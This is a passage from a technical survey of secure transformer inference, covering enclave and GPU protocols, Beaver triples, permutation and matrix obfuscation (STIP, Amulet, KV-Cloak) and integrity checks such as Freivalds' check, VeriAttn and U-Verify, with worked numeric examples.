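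No one outside the team seems to have published a test of either protocol or an attack on one. Among systems from 2026, Talaria and Bifrost instead compute softmax inside the enclave, and VeriAttn runs all of attention on the accelerator without hiding the data.

### Multiplication triples

In 1991, Donald Beaver proposed a way to multiply two secret numbers using what are now called Beaver triples or multiplication triples. The method needs two servers, each holding one of two random-looking shares that add up to each secret. As *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains, the servers can add secrets or multiply them by public weights without communicating, but they have to exchange data to multiply two secrets.

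A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c = ab. A trusted party called the dealer prepares it and gives each server a share of all three numbers. To multiply the secrets x and y, the servers reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. They then use the identity

xy = c + db + ea + de

Suppose x = 3, y = 5, a = 7 and b = 11, so c = 77. The servers reveal d = −4 and e = −6. The dealer has split a into 3 and 4, b into 5 and 6, and c into 30 and 47. The first server computes 30 − 4·5 − 6·3 + 24 = 16, where 24 is de. The second computes 47 − 4·6 − 6·4 = −1. The two results are shares of the product, since 16 − 1 = 15. In practice, all of this arithmetic is done in a finite field or modulo a power of two.

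The revealed differences are masked with one-time pads, so they disclose nothing about x and y. Unlike OutAttnMult, the method does not need to send a scaled copy of a mask. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication, so *Flash* (2024), a system for private inference on image networks, requires newly generated triples for every operation.

The same identity works for matrices, so one triple of matrices can cover a whole attention product. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) lists MPCFormer among the transformer systems that use triples from a dealer. Each product adds a round of communication, and the servers must trust the dealer. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) compares triples with replicated secret sharing, in which several parties hold overlapping shares. Triples are more efficient once the input has arrived, while replicated sharing performs well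 when the preparation beforehand is also counted.

An enclave can act as the dealer. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020) presents Otak, a system in which enclave machines prepare the triples in advance and send the shares to two ordinary machines, which do the multiplications. The enclaves also prepare keys for a second cryptographic method that handles the non-linear functions. They therefore never have to process the user's data.

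*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for whole matrices. Trusted hardware draws random matrices A and B and computes C = AB inside its protected boundary. The protocol forbids exposing both A and B to a GPU because the differences X − A and Y − B become public during the multiplication. Anyone who also knew A and B could add them back to recover the secret matrices X and Y. The protocol attaches authentication tags to the shares to detect a server that cheats.

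Triples are harder to use with one enclave and one accelerator. The two servers must not collude, because an operator who controls both can combine their shares. The enclave could act as one of the servers, but each server has to multiply the public differences by its shares of A and B. For matrices, those multiplications are as large as the product the enclave was meant to offload.

Preparing the triples also takes the enclave a lot of computation. For a head with 6,000 tokens and queries of length 128, computing C = AB takes 4.6 billion multiplications, as many as the attention product itself. OutAttnMult avoids this by having the accelerator multiply the masks, but its secrecy then depends on the shuffle.

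### Changing the model to avoid the product

A designer can also remove some of the products that are hard to mask. *TEESlice* (2024) replaces part of a model's attention with linear attention. A linear attention module joins the queries and keys and multiplies them by a fixed weight matrix, instead of by each other, before applying softmax. It then combines the result with the values through another multiplication by fixed weights. An enclave can mask these multiplications with a one-time pad, as in any linear layer.

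Linear attention works less well than ordinary attention, and replacing every attention module with it greatly reduces the model's performance. TEESlice therefore gives each module a parameter β and, after training, switches only the modules with a small β to linear attention. The other modules still multiply two secret matrices. TEESlice also requires training the model for this purpose, whereas TwinShield works with existing models once their numbers are in the right format.

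## Can attention run on shuffled or rotated data?

TwinShield returns to the enclave several times in every layer because the enclave has to remove each mask before the next step. Other systems keep the data transformed between steps and transform the weights to match, so that the secret transformations cancel and the accelerator can run whole layers without the enclave.

Softmax still gives usable results if its inputs are shuffled, but not if they are mixed together. The systems described below that compute attention on shuffled or rotated data therefore expose the true attention scores, either in their original order or shuffled.

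### Transformations that cancel

Suppose the accelerator receives XN instead of the data X, where N is a secret invertible matrix. If it also holds N⁻¹WM instead of the weights W, it computes

(XN)(N⁻¹WM) = XWM

N cancels, and the result is multiplied by a new secret matrix, M. The next layer's weights begin with the factor M⁻¹, which cancels M. The owner of the weights can compute all these products once, before any request arrives.

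For example, the input (3, 5) and the weights (2, 4) give 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. If N adds the first input number to the second, the accelerator receives (3, 8). N⁻¹ turns the weights into (−2, 4), and the accelerator computes 3·(−2) + 8·4 = 26.

A matrix to the right of X changes its columns, which hold the features of each token. Inside attention, the queries and keys can share such a matrix. If M is orthogonal, it cancels in the scores:

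(QM)(KM)ᵀ = QMMᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 5. The rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns them into (−1, 2) and (1, 3), whose score is also 5. The accelerator never receives the original query or key, but it computes their score. Any invertible matrix B also preserves the score if the queries are multiplied by Bᵀ and the keys by B⁻¹.

Multiplying X on the left by a matrix changes its rows, which are the tokens, and so changes the scores that softmax receives. Softmax turns the scores (1, 2, 3) into the weights (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Reordering the scores to (3, 1, 2) gives the same weights in the new order, (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), because each weight depends only on its own score and on the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, which is the same in any order.

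Mixing the scores does not work. If the accelerator received the sum of the first two scores in place of the first, it would compute softmax on (3, 2, 3) and get (0.42, 0.16, 0.42). Mixing the correct weights in the same way gives (0.335, 0.245, 0.665). The only matrix that these systems put to the left of the data in attention is therefore a permutation, π. Leaving out the division by √d,

softmax((πQ)(πK)ᵀ)(πV) = π · softmax(QKᵀ)V

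The attention output is correct, with its rows in the secret order.

### The causal mask and rotary encoding

Two features of today's language models make this harder. One is the causal mask, a table that stops each token from attending to later ones and is unrelated to the random masks that hide data. If the tokens are in a secret order, the accelerator needs the table C in the same order, as πCπᵀ. Yuan and colleagues point out that the server knows the ordinary table, so it can infer π from the shuffled one. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on, so the number of permitted entries in a row reveals the token's position.

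Short prompts have a further weakness, because few orders are possible. Five tokens have only 120.

The other feature is rotary position encoding, which models such as LLaMA and Qwen use to represent word order. After computing the queries and keys, the model splits each one into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

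Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys after W_Q and W_K are applied and before the scores are computed. A secret matrix built into those weights therefore acts before the rotation, but it must still cancel in QKᵀ. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a secret matrix can be built into these weights if and only if it commutes with the rotation, meaning that the order in which the two are applied doesn't change the result.

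Many permutations do not commute with rotations. Rotating the pair (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), and then swapping the two numbers gives (1, 0). Swapping first and then rotating gives (−1, 0). Rotations within a pair do commute, since turning by 30 degrees and then by 50 is the same as turning by 50 and then by 30. Luo and colleagues therefore build their secret matrix from small blocks, each of which rotates and scales one pair.

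### STIP: shuffled features and three parties

STIP hides prompts from the company that runs a model, and hides the model's weights from both that company and the users. Its basic design, described in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023), divides trust among three parties and does not rely on an enclave. The parties are a developer who owns the weights, a server company that owns the GPUs, and a data owner who sends prompts, all assumed to be honest-but-curious.

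The developer and the server company must not collude, because the developer knows how the users' data are shuffled. Yuan and colleagues based this arrangement on two of their own services, a campus security chatbot and an in-car assistant. They had trained the models but needed another company's cloud to serve them.

An extended version of the paper appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The protocol works as follows:

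1. The developer draws secret permutations, shuffles the weights and sends the shuffled model to the server.
2. The developer gives each user two of the permutations, π for the input and another for the output.
3. The user's device turns the prompt into embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. It puts the numbers in each list in the order π and sends them to the server.
4. The server runs its usual inference code on the shuffled model.
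5. The user's device puts the output back in order.

Because of the causal mask, STIP shuffles only features and leaves the tokens in their original order. Each layer also has three inner permutations, π₁, π₂ and π₃, which the developer keeps secret from the users. In the attention part, they work like this:

| Step | Weights on the server | Result on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | πᵀW_Qπ₁ | Qπ₁ |
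| Keys | πᵀW_Kπ₁ | Kπ₁ |
| Scores | none | QKᵀ |
| Values | πᵀW_Vπ₂ | Vπ₂ |
| Output projection | π₂ᵀW_Oπ | attention output in the order π |

The result is in the order required by the next step. The feed-forward part uses π₃ in the same way. Its non-linear function acts on each number separately, and normalisation depends on a row's average and spread, which are the same in any order. Yuan and colleagues prove that the user recovers the original model's exact output. The server can also use an ordinary KV cache, because STIP changes only the values of the weights.

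The inner permutations keep the weights shuffled even if the server learns π. A server that obtained one embedding in both plain and shuffled form could recover π by matching the columns. It could then read that user's later embeddings, and if π were the only permutation, it could also restore all the weights. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend changing the permutations regularly and spreading users over several differently shuffled copies of the model.

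They give two arguments that the data stay secret. The first relies on the number of possible orders, as in TransLinkGuard. The second relies on distance correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two sets of numbers are related. They prove that shuffled data have, on average, no higher a distance correlation with the original than a random one-dimensional projection of the original has. In their measurements, the correlation fell from 0.14 for embeddings with 128 features to 0.017 for embeddings with 8,192.

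Yuan and colleagues call this guarantee "weaker than absolute cryptographic secrecy". A low correlation means the shuffled numbers look unrelated to the originals when compared position by position. But every original number is still there, and correlation does not measure how hard it would be to recover the original order.

The server also sees the true scores and attention weights, in the original token order. *CENTAUR* (2024), which presents a rival system, reports that an attack on an unprotected intermediate result can effectively recover the private input. The same attack produced only garbled text when the data were permuted, but it did not include any attempt to recover the permutation.

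The published proofs do not cover rotary encoding. Yuan and colleagues tested LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that the predictions matched those of the original models. They prove their method for LLaMA's normalisation and feed-forward part, but do not explain how π₁, which shuffles the queries and keys, is compatible with the rotation that follows. Their example code, for GPT-2, leaves out the inner permutations for simplicity.

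The 2026 version adds an optional enclave for cases where the server and the user are the same party, such as a phone owner running a company's model. Without the enclave, that party could learn the transformation by collecting many prompts and their shuffled embeddings. The enclave computes the embeddings and multiplies each token's embedding by a fresh random number.

The enclave also applies the causal mask and softmax in the first layer, where each score arrives multiplied by the random numbers of both its tokens. For example, a score of 2 with the factors 3 and 5 arrives as 30, and the enclave divides it by 15 before applying softmax. Its only other steps are two small ones, a normalisation in the last layer and the final reordering. In the original transformer design, normalisation removes the random factors at the end of the first attention part, so the middle layers run as they would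 without an enclave.

### Amulet: secret matrices on both sides

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to protect a model's weights from the owner of the device. It does not hide the input, which belongs to the owner. The enclave transforms the whole model once and stores the result in ordinary memory, where the GPU can use it.

In a linear layer, Amulet puts secret matrices on both sides of the data and of the weights. The data become PXN, where P mixes the rows and N mixes the features, and the weights become N⁻¹WM. The GPU computes

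(PXN)(N⁻¹WM) = P(XW)M

These matrices multiply the data rather than being added to it, although Mao and colleagues call them masks. Unlike a permutation, the masks mix the numbers, so the original weights no longer appear in the result.

**Non-linear functions.** A function such as ReLU needs the true values or simple multiples of them, but the device owner could use the true values to solve for the weights. Amulet handles this with a procedure called absorb-shuffle-squeeze:

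1. The GPU enlarges the disguised data by replacing each number with a block of multiples of it.
2. It multiplies the result by two matrices that the enclave has prepared. Together they cancel P and the secret matrix on the right, multiply the true values by secret positive factors, and shuffle the rows and columns of the enlarged matrix.
3. The GPU applies the non-linear function to every number.
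4. Further multiplications restore the original disguise, and the GPU reduces the matrix to its original size.

Suppose the true values are 4 and −3, and the secret factors are 0.5 and 0.2. The GPU holds the products 2, 0.8, −1.5 and −0.6 in a secret order. ReLU turns them into 2, 0.8, 0 and 0. Dividing by the factors gives 4 and 0, the correct result.

As in SOTER, this works because ReLU preserves positive factors. GELU, a smoother function that many transformers use, does not, so for GELU Mao and colleagues set exactly one factor in each block to 1. After the GPU applies GELU, matrices keep only the results for that factor. The enclave can prepare all these matrices before the input arrives.

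**Attention.** In attention, Amulet has to use a permutation π on the left, because softmax would not survive any other mixing of the tokens. The data enter as πXN. Each head has its own secret matrices B and S, and the enclave stores the weights as N⁻¹W_QBᵀ, N⁻¹W_KB⁻¹ and N⁻¹W_VS. The GPU then obtains

queries: πQBᵀ,  keys: πKB⁻¹,  values: πVS

When it multiplies the queries by the keys, B cancels:

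(πQBᵀ)(πKB⁻¹)ᵀ = πQKᵀπᵀ

The GPU computes softmax on these scores and multiplies the resulting attention weights by πVS. The transformed output projection removes S and applies N, so the output has π on the left and N on the right, as the input did. The GPU can therefore add the layer's input to its output, as transformers do. These steps add no arithmetic during inference.

The GPU therefore holds the true scores in a different order. For example, a row with the scores (1, 2, 3) might be stored as (3, 1, 2). Mao and colleagues summarize the section with a formula that replaces π with a general matrix P, but their derivation supports the formula only when P is a permutation.

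The equations include neither a causal mask nor rotary encoding, so they describe a model such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which has a causal mask, but they do not explain how Amulet applies the mask to shuffled tokens. They tested both models on a sentiment-classification dataset and do not describe a KV cache.

Layer normalisation subtracts a row's average and divides by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to the whole row or scaling it by a positive number doesn't change the result. For example, the rows (1, 3) and (7, 11) both become (−1, 1). Amulet uses this to disguise the input with a secret scaling and a secret constant. The output is the true normalised values with their rows and columns shuffled.

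**Exchanges with the enclave.** Each request needs only two exchanges between the enclave and the GPU. In the first, the enclave subtracts a fresh random matrix T from the input, multiplies the difference by secret matrices on both sides and sends the result to the GPU. After the first layer, the GPU adds a prepared correction that cancels the effect of T. In the second, the enclave receives the disguised final result, restores it and returns only the answer, such as a class label.

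Mao and colleagues prove three theorems, one each for the input layer, the non-linear activation functions and the linear layers in between. Each theorem states that the attacker's observations contain no information about the secret, which is the weights in the linear layers and the input data in the activation functions. The theorems assume independently drawn random invertible matrices on both sides.

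The paper's theorems do not cover attention or softmax. In those steps, the matrix on the left is only a permutation, the GPU sees the true scores, and the matrices for W_Q and W_K are not independent, since both are derived from B. The paper therefore does not prove its general claim that the transformed model reveals nothing about the weights.

The proof for linear layers also has a gap. Its conclusion that the attacker learns nothing rests on the claim that any weight matrix could have produced what the attacker sees, but some matrices may be more likely than others. Suppose a single weight w is disguised as w·s/q, where s and q are random numbers between −1 and 1. A disguised value near 1 is 100 times as likely if the weight is 1 as if it is 100. The disguised value therefore contains some information about the weight, although this does not give an attacker a way to recover the weights.

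### PermLLM, KV-Shield and KV-Cloak

Three other systems use shuffling for only part of the work.

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shuffles data to avoid computing softmax with slow cryptography. It has no enclave. The model provider and the user compute the matrix products with multiplication triples, which a third party prepares in advance.

For softmax, the user receives the true scores in a secret order that changes each time, computes the weights in plaintext and returns them as shares. The protocol shuffles the scores within each head separately and then shuffles the heads, giving h!(n!)ʰ possible arrangements for h heads and n tokens. With 32 heads, there are more than 2¹¹⁷ arrangements even for a single token.

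The scores go to the user, who already knows the prompt, so the shuffling mainly protects the provider's model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the user still sees the complete set of values and that the security of shuffling is a non-standard assumption.

KV-Shield, proposed by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*, protects conversations on a phone from a malicious program that reads the GPU's fast local memory. The enclave multiplies W_Q, W_K and W_V by a secret permutation R, so the GPU stores shuffled keys and values. R cancels in the attention scores, but the attention output is still shuffled. The enclave restores the output's order in every layer, which Yang and colleagues found too slow for real-time use.

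KV-Shield's designers checked only in theory that its calculation is correct, and their equations leave out rotary encoding. Luo and colleagues argue that KV-Shield does not work with rotary encoding. They also object that a fixed shuffle keeps the statistical distribution of the numbers and adds no fresh randomness, so an attacker can learn from repeated observations.

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to address these problems. It protects the KV cache in storage and in transit, but not during computation. They assume that the attacker knows the weights and can read the stored cache, but cannot see the values inside the GPU while it computes. They also assume that the secret matrices stay in an enclave.

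KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens and stores the keys of each block as

K′ = SP̂(K + A)M

S and M are secret invertible matrices, and P̂ is a fresh permutation of the tokens in the block. A contains numbers much larger than any in K. The system can later use these as markers to work out the order, so it does not have to store P̂. The values get the same kind of protection.

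Before computing attention, the system removes S and A but leaves the tokens shuffled. The shuffling does not affect the result as long as the keys and values have the same order, because attention sums the weighted values and rotary encoding has already built each token's position into its key. M can also stay, since the matching matrix in W_Q cancels it.

Luo and colleagues estimate that recovering the secret matrices would take about (b²d + bd²)·b! steps, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the length of a key vector, and they call this infeasible. For b = 16 and d = 128, the formula gives about 2⁶² steps, far below the usual 128-bit standard. With blocks of 64 tokens, b! alone is about 2²⁹⁶. As with TwinShield, though, such a count does not prove that the scheme is secure.

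### When the original weights are public

A fixed permutation of the weights gives little protection if anyone can download the originals. Belikov and Fedotov raise this objection to both STIP and KV-Shield. They describe STIP's shuffled weights as W′ = πᵀW and KV-Shield's as WR. An attacker who knows W and can read the shuffled version can solve for the permutation. For example, if the original rows begin with 2, 4 and 7 and the shuffled rows begin with 7, 2 and 4, the attacker can see how the rows were reordered. The attacker can then unshuffle the user's data too.

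For STIP, the equation is a simplification, because the developer also shuffles the columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V with inner permutations. But Yuan and colleagues do not claim to protect a model whose weights are known. They argue that once the weights have leaked, there is no reason to keep attacking the scheme. That is true for someone who wants to steal the model, but it does not help a user whose prompts are protected by the same permutations.

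The weights may also be less secret than assumed. Yuan and colleagues built the models for their own two services by fine-tuning openly available ones, so an attacker could start from similar weights.

The objection does not apply to every system that shuffles data. Belikov and Fedotov consider PermLLM safe for public models because it protects the prompt with secret shares and draws a new permutation each time. They say the same of their own system, GELO, which uses a fresh matrix for every batch. Because both systems keep the secret out of the weights, they have to undo their disguises much more often than STIP or Amulet.

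*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, a system that keeps a fixed transformation but tries to make it harder to find. The client secretly changes which number stands for each token, adjusts the model to match, and sends the adjusted model to the server. AloePri does not use an enclave.

To hide the reassignment, the client adds random noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret invertible matrices. The server then cannot directly match the rows of the two versions, but the model's results are no longer exact. In tests with models of up to 671 billion parameters, the attacks that Lin and colleagues tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. One of these attacks counted how often each disguised token appears, which a server can do because the reassignment stays the same from one request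 to the next.

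## How can an enclave check attention it did not compute?

Masking and shuffling hide data, but they do not stop an accelerator from returning wrong results. GELO, Talaria and STIP assume that the accelerator follows the protocol. An operator who departs from the protocol can change a model's answer without learning any secret. Saini and colleagues warn that subtle changes could bypass a model's security filters or cause a specific misclassification.

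Rūsiņš Freivalds published an efficient integrity check for matrix products in 1977. It does not work for the exponentials in softmax, so VeriAttn and TwinShield each add a second test for them.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose the accelerator returns a matrix C, and the enclave wants to know whether C equals AB. The check has four steps:

1. The enclave draws a random vector r and keeps it secret.
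2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result to get A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if A(Br) and Cr are equal.

For example, let A be the single row (3, 5) and let B have the columns (2, 4) and (1, 3), so the correct results are 26 and 18. With r = (2, 3), Br is (7, 17), and A(Br) is 3·7 + 5·17 = 106. The correct results also give 26·2 + 18·3 = 106. If the accelerator returns 27 and 18, the enclave gets 108 instead of 106 and rejects them.

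The wrong results 29 and 16 would pass, because the errors of 3 and −2 cancel: 3·2 − 2·3 = 0. To find such a pair, the accelerator would have to guess the ratio between the entries of r. Once the other entries are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies a given error makes the sum cancel. If the enclave draws each entry from S equally likely values, a wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/S. With two possible values, this bound is 1/2, and 20 rounds with fresh vectors reduce it to about one in a million. With entries from all of TwinShield's finite field, the bound is about 1 in 16.8 million after a single round.

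Checking the result takes much less computation than recomputing it because the enclave only multiplies matrices by vectors. For a head with 6,000 tokens and value vectors of length 128, multiplying the attention weights by V takes 4.6 billion multiplications. Checking the result takes 37.5 million, about 1/120 as many.

The check needs exact arithmetic, such as arithmetic in a finite field. Floating-point arithmetic rounds at every step, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A(Br) and Cr combine the same numbers in different orders, so even a correctly computed floating-point C would often fail an exact equality test.

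Freivalds' check also relies on the rule that A(Br) equals (AB)r. The exponential in softmax has no such rule because it acts on each number separately, so a system that has only this check must keep softmax in the enclave.

### VeriAttn's check for products

In VeriAttn (Chen et al., June 2026), the GPU computes the scores, the exponentials and the product with V. It returns the matrix of exponentials, E, and the product U = EV. The enclave checks both, adds up each row of E and divides the matching row of U by the sum.

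VeriAttn checks U with Hao Ji, Michael Mascagni and Yaohang Li's 2020 floating-point version of Freivalds' check. The enclave draws the entries of a secret vector w from the standard normal distribution. It accepts U if every entry of E(Vw) − Uw lies within a tolerance ε of zero. Chen and colleagues measured these differences on honest GPU runs and set ε to twice the largest one.

If a row of U contains errors whose squares add up to σ², multiplying the row by w turns them into a single random number with standard deviation σ. This number falls within the tolerance with probability

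2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. If several rows are wrong, the largest σ gives an upper limit. The enclave can repeat the test with independent vectors, and a wrong result must pass every time. Chen and colleagues used ten repetitions in their tests. The formula then gives these limits:

| Size of the error, σ | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten tests |
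|---|---|---|
| half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2.2% |
| twice the tolerance | 38% | 1 in 15,000 |
| ten times the tolerance | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |

### VeriAttn's check for exponentials

To check the exponentials, VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The enclave draws a secret whole number, called a coefficient, for each score in a row. It raises each returned exponential to the power of its coefficient, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm of the product. The logarithm should equal the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its coefficient.

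Suppose the scores are 1 and 2 and the secret coefficients are 2 and 3. The weighted sum of the scores is 2·1 + 3·2 = 8. An honest GPU returns e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e² ≈ 7.389, and the enclave computes

log(2.718² · 7.389³) = log(2,981) = 8

If the GPU returns 7.5 instead of 7.389, the logarithm is 8.04. The residual is the difference between this logarithm and the expected sum, here about 0.04.

The enclave can compute the weighted sum without having the individual scores. For a query q and keys k₁ and k₂,

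2(q·k₁) + 3(q·k₂) = q·(2k₁ + 3k₂)

The enclave combines the keys first, then multiplies the query by the result once. The same test also checks the scores, since a wrong score would produce a wrong exponential.

Recomputing one head for a 6,000-token prompt would require up to 36 million exponentials. The check requires only 6,000 logarithms, one per row, plus multiplications. On Qwen3-14B, this check was 19.5 times as fast as recomputing the exponentials, and checking the product with V was 11.4 times as fast as recomputing it.

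These savings depend on using the same coefficients for every row, which lets the enclave keep a running weighted sum of the keys and update it at each token. Chen and colleagues describe this in their main text, but their pseudocode draws new coefficients for each row. The enclave would then have to combine the keys separately for every row, which would take as many multiplications as computing the scores.

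A product of thousands of exponentials can easily become too large or too small for a floating-point number. The enclave therefore stores it as m·eᶜ, with c chosen to keep m within a safe range. The logarithm of the product is then log m + c.

Rounding also affects this check, so the enclave multiplies the residual by a secret random number from the standard normal distribution and compares the result with another tolerance, ε′. Chen and colleagues prove that a wrong row passes with a probability of at most

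(1/N + (2Φ(ε′/σ′) − 1)ᵍ)ᵗ

Here N is the number of possible coefficients, t is the number of times the enclave draws a fresh set of them, and g is the number of random multipliers for each set. σ′ is the smallest residual the check is meant to detect.

The term 1/N covers errors that cancel exactly. If the coefficients were 2 and 3, a GPU could add 0.3 to the first logarithm and subtract 0.2 from the second, because 2·0.3 − 3·0.2 = 0. But the GPU has no access to the coefficients, so it can make errors cancel only by chance. If only one exponential is wrong, no other error can cancel it, and the 1/N term disappears. The other term covers a nonzero residual that passes because the random multiplier happens to be small.

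In the proof, the enclave draws the coefficients after the GPU has returned its results, whereas in the system it draws them in advance and keeps them secret. The argument works either way if the GPU has no information about the coefficients when it produces its results.

### What the tolerance lets through

An enclave that tolerates rounding errors also accepts deliberate changes of the same size. The proof treats any change whose residual stays within the tolerance as rounding, including errors that almost cancel, so it doesn't limit how often such changes pass.

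Chen and colleagues argue that language models tolerate small numerical errors, as studies of low-precision models have shown. They compared VeriAttn with ordinary inference on four models, generating 100 tokens from a 6,000-token prompt. The most likely token was the same at every position, and the scores for possible next tokens differed by at most 0.0031. These runs contained only ordinary rounding errors, so they do not show what an attacker could achieve by choosing errors just within the tolerance in every layer.

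In another experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted faults into the GPU's results. They ran 1,000 trials for each of the two checks in both prefill and decoding, and the enclave detected every fault. It rejected none of the 1,000 fault-free runs in each setting.

Each fault changed a randomly chosen number by 1%, or by 0.01 if the number was smaller than 1. For a small exponential, 0.01 is a large change. A value of 0.001 becomes either 0.011, which is 11 times the correct value, or −0.009, which the enclave rejects because exponentials are always positive. The checks caught random faults of this size, but the experiment did not test an attacker who tries to stay within the tolerance.

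The enclave also rejects exponentials of exactly zero, although a GPU that is working correctly can produce them by rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, e⁻¹⁸ rounds to zero. Chen and colleagues do not explain how VeriAttn handles these zeros, though none of their fault-free runs failed.

### Checking while the GPU works

During prefill, the GPU still has to send the enclave one exponential for every score. But these exponentials require only one transfer of a matrix this size, while computing softmax in the enclave requires two. The GPU can also continue with its own exponentials without waiting for the enclave to check them.

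VeriAttn keeps both processors busy by dividing the work into groups of heads and each group's exponentials into blocks of rows. While the GPU computes one block, an earlier one is being sent to the enclave, and the enclave is checking the block before that and summing each of its rows. The check on U has to wait for the whole group because it needs the complete matrices.

Very small blocks add scheduling work, so the best division depends on prompt length. Chen and colleagues used 2 groups of heads and 16 blocks of rows for prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and 8 groups and 32 blocks for prompts of more than 3,000.

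During decoding, the enclave keeps the complete KV cache, and the GPU keeps as much of it as fits in its memory. For the GPU to process the rest, the enclave would have to send it again for every new token. VeriAttn sends only part of the rest, and the enclave computes attention for the remaining tokens.

The two partial results are easy to combine because neither processor divides by the row sum. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the values are 10, 20 and 30. The GPU handles the first two tokens and returns the exponentials 7.39 and 2.72 and their weighted sum of the values, 128.3. The enclave checks these numbers and adds the exponentials to get 10.1. For the third token, it computes an exponential of 1 and a weighted value of 30. The combined result is (128.3 + 30)/(10.1 + 1), or about 14.2, which is also the output of ordinary attention.

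VeriAttn adjusts the division of work between the enclave and the GPU as it runs. It sends more of the cache to the GPU if the enclave takes too long, and gives the enclave more work if the enclave is idle while the GPU waits for transfers. In tests with the whole cache initially in the enclave, sending 40–60% of it to the GPU usually worked best.

The check on products also becomes quicker during decoding, because the enclave stores Vw and appends one number to it for each new token. With 10,000 tokens and value vectors of length 128, one test takes about 10,000 multiplications per token, compared with 1.28 million for recomputing the product.

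VeriAttn protects only integrity. Anyone who can read the GPU's memory can see the true queries, keys, values and scores.

### U-Verify: checks on masked data

TwinShield combines secrecy with an integrity check called U-Verify. Its check on products resembles Freivalds', but the accelerator does part of the checking work. The enclave draws a secret vector h and computes hQ, a weighted sum of the queries. It adds this to Q as an extra row, and OutAttnMult then masks and shuffles all the rows. Once the enclave has recovered the results, it tests whether

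h(QKᵀ) = (hQ)Kᵀ

For example, suppose the queries are 3 and 4, the key is 5 and h = (2, 3). The extra row is 2·3 + 3·4 = 18, and the accelerator returns 15, 20 and 90. The enclave computes 2·15 + 3·20 = 90, which matches the third result, so it accepts them.

Freivalds' check requires three matrix-vector products in the enclave, whereas U-Verify requires two. Xue and colleagues measured about 33% less checking time with U-Verify. For one attention product in BERT, the check still took more than half of the enclave's time after the input arrived (0.76 of 1.41 milliseconds).

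This saving also depends on the attacker being unable to identify the extra row. Xue and colleagues write that integrity holds under this assumption, and they cite Freivalds' 1/S limit on the error probability. That limit applies when the enclave computes both sides of the comparison, but in U-Verify the accelerator supplies the right-hand side. Xue and colleagues do not separately prove the limit for this arrangement.

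The test for exponentials uses the same identity as VeriAttn's. For scores 1 and 2 with coefficients 2 and 3, the enclave inserts the weighted sum, 8, at a random position among the scores. OutSoftMax masks all three numbers. After unmasking the results, the enclave checks that 2.718² · 7.389³ equals e⁸.

Small coefficients make the check faster because they require fewer multiplications. As the largest allowed coefficient rose from 2 to 7, the speedup over computing exponentials in the enclave fell from 7.4 times to 5.3 times. But small coefficients are also easier to guess. Xue and colleagues put an attacker's chance of changing one exponential undetected at 1/(n·2ᵈ), where n is the number of exponentials and 2ᵈ is the number of possible coefficients. For 256 exponentials and two possible coefficients, the chance is 1 in 512. They argue that the masks make an attack much harder than this.

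The numbers in this check can become very large. If 256 scores average 2 and their coefficients average 1.5, the weighted sum is 768. The number e⁷⁶⁸, which has 334 digits, is too large for 64-bit floating point. VeriAttn avoids this by comparing logarithms. Xue and colleagues do not explain how U-Verify handles such numbers, and they test for exact equality without specifying a tolerance for rounding.

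| | VeriAttn | U-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Products | floating point, with a tolerance | finite field, exact equality |
| Exponentials | logarithms, with a tolerance | exact equality, number format not specified |
| Source of the value for comparison | enclave | accelerator, from a hidden extra input |
| What must stay secret | random vectors, coefficients and multipliers | random vectors, coefficients and the position of the extra input |
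| Attention data on the accelerator | unmasked | masked |

### Hidden inputs with known answers

SOTER and TSQP test the accelerator with combinations of ten inputs that the enclave stores along with their correct outputs. For each test, the enclave combines the inputs using fresh random coefficients and shuffles the resulting test input into a batch of real data. It then compares the accelerator's output for the test input with the same combination of the stored outputs.

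Suppose the weights are (2, 4) and the enclave has stored inputs (1, 3) and (2, 1) with outputs 14 and 8. With coefficients 2 and 3, the test input is (8, 9). The expected output is 2·14 + 3·8 = 52, which equals the result of applying the weights directly to the test input, 8·2 + 9·4.

A test takes little computation because the enclave never multiplies by the weights during it. For a matrix that turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, as in LLaMA-3 8B, a test with ten stored pairs takes about 184,000 multiplications, compared with 58.7 million to compute the answer from scratch. One test input can serve a whole batch of real data.

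The enclave checks only the result for the test input, never the results that the model uses, so the method works only if the accelerator cannot tell the test input from real data. Shen and colleagues report that SOTER detected tampering within ten tests with a probability of 99.9%, as expected if each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Saini and colleagues later bypassed the check by exploiting the small, fixed set of stored inputs.

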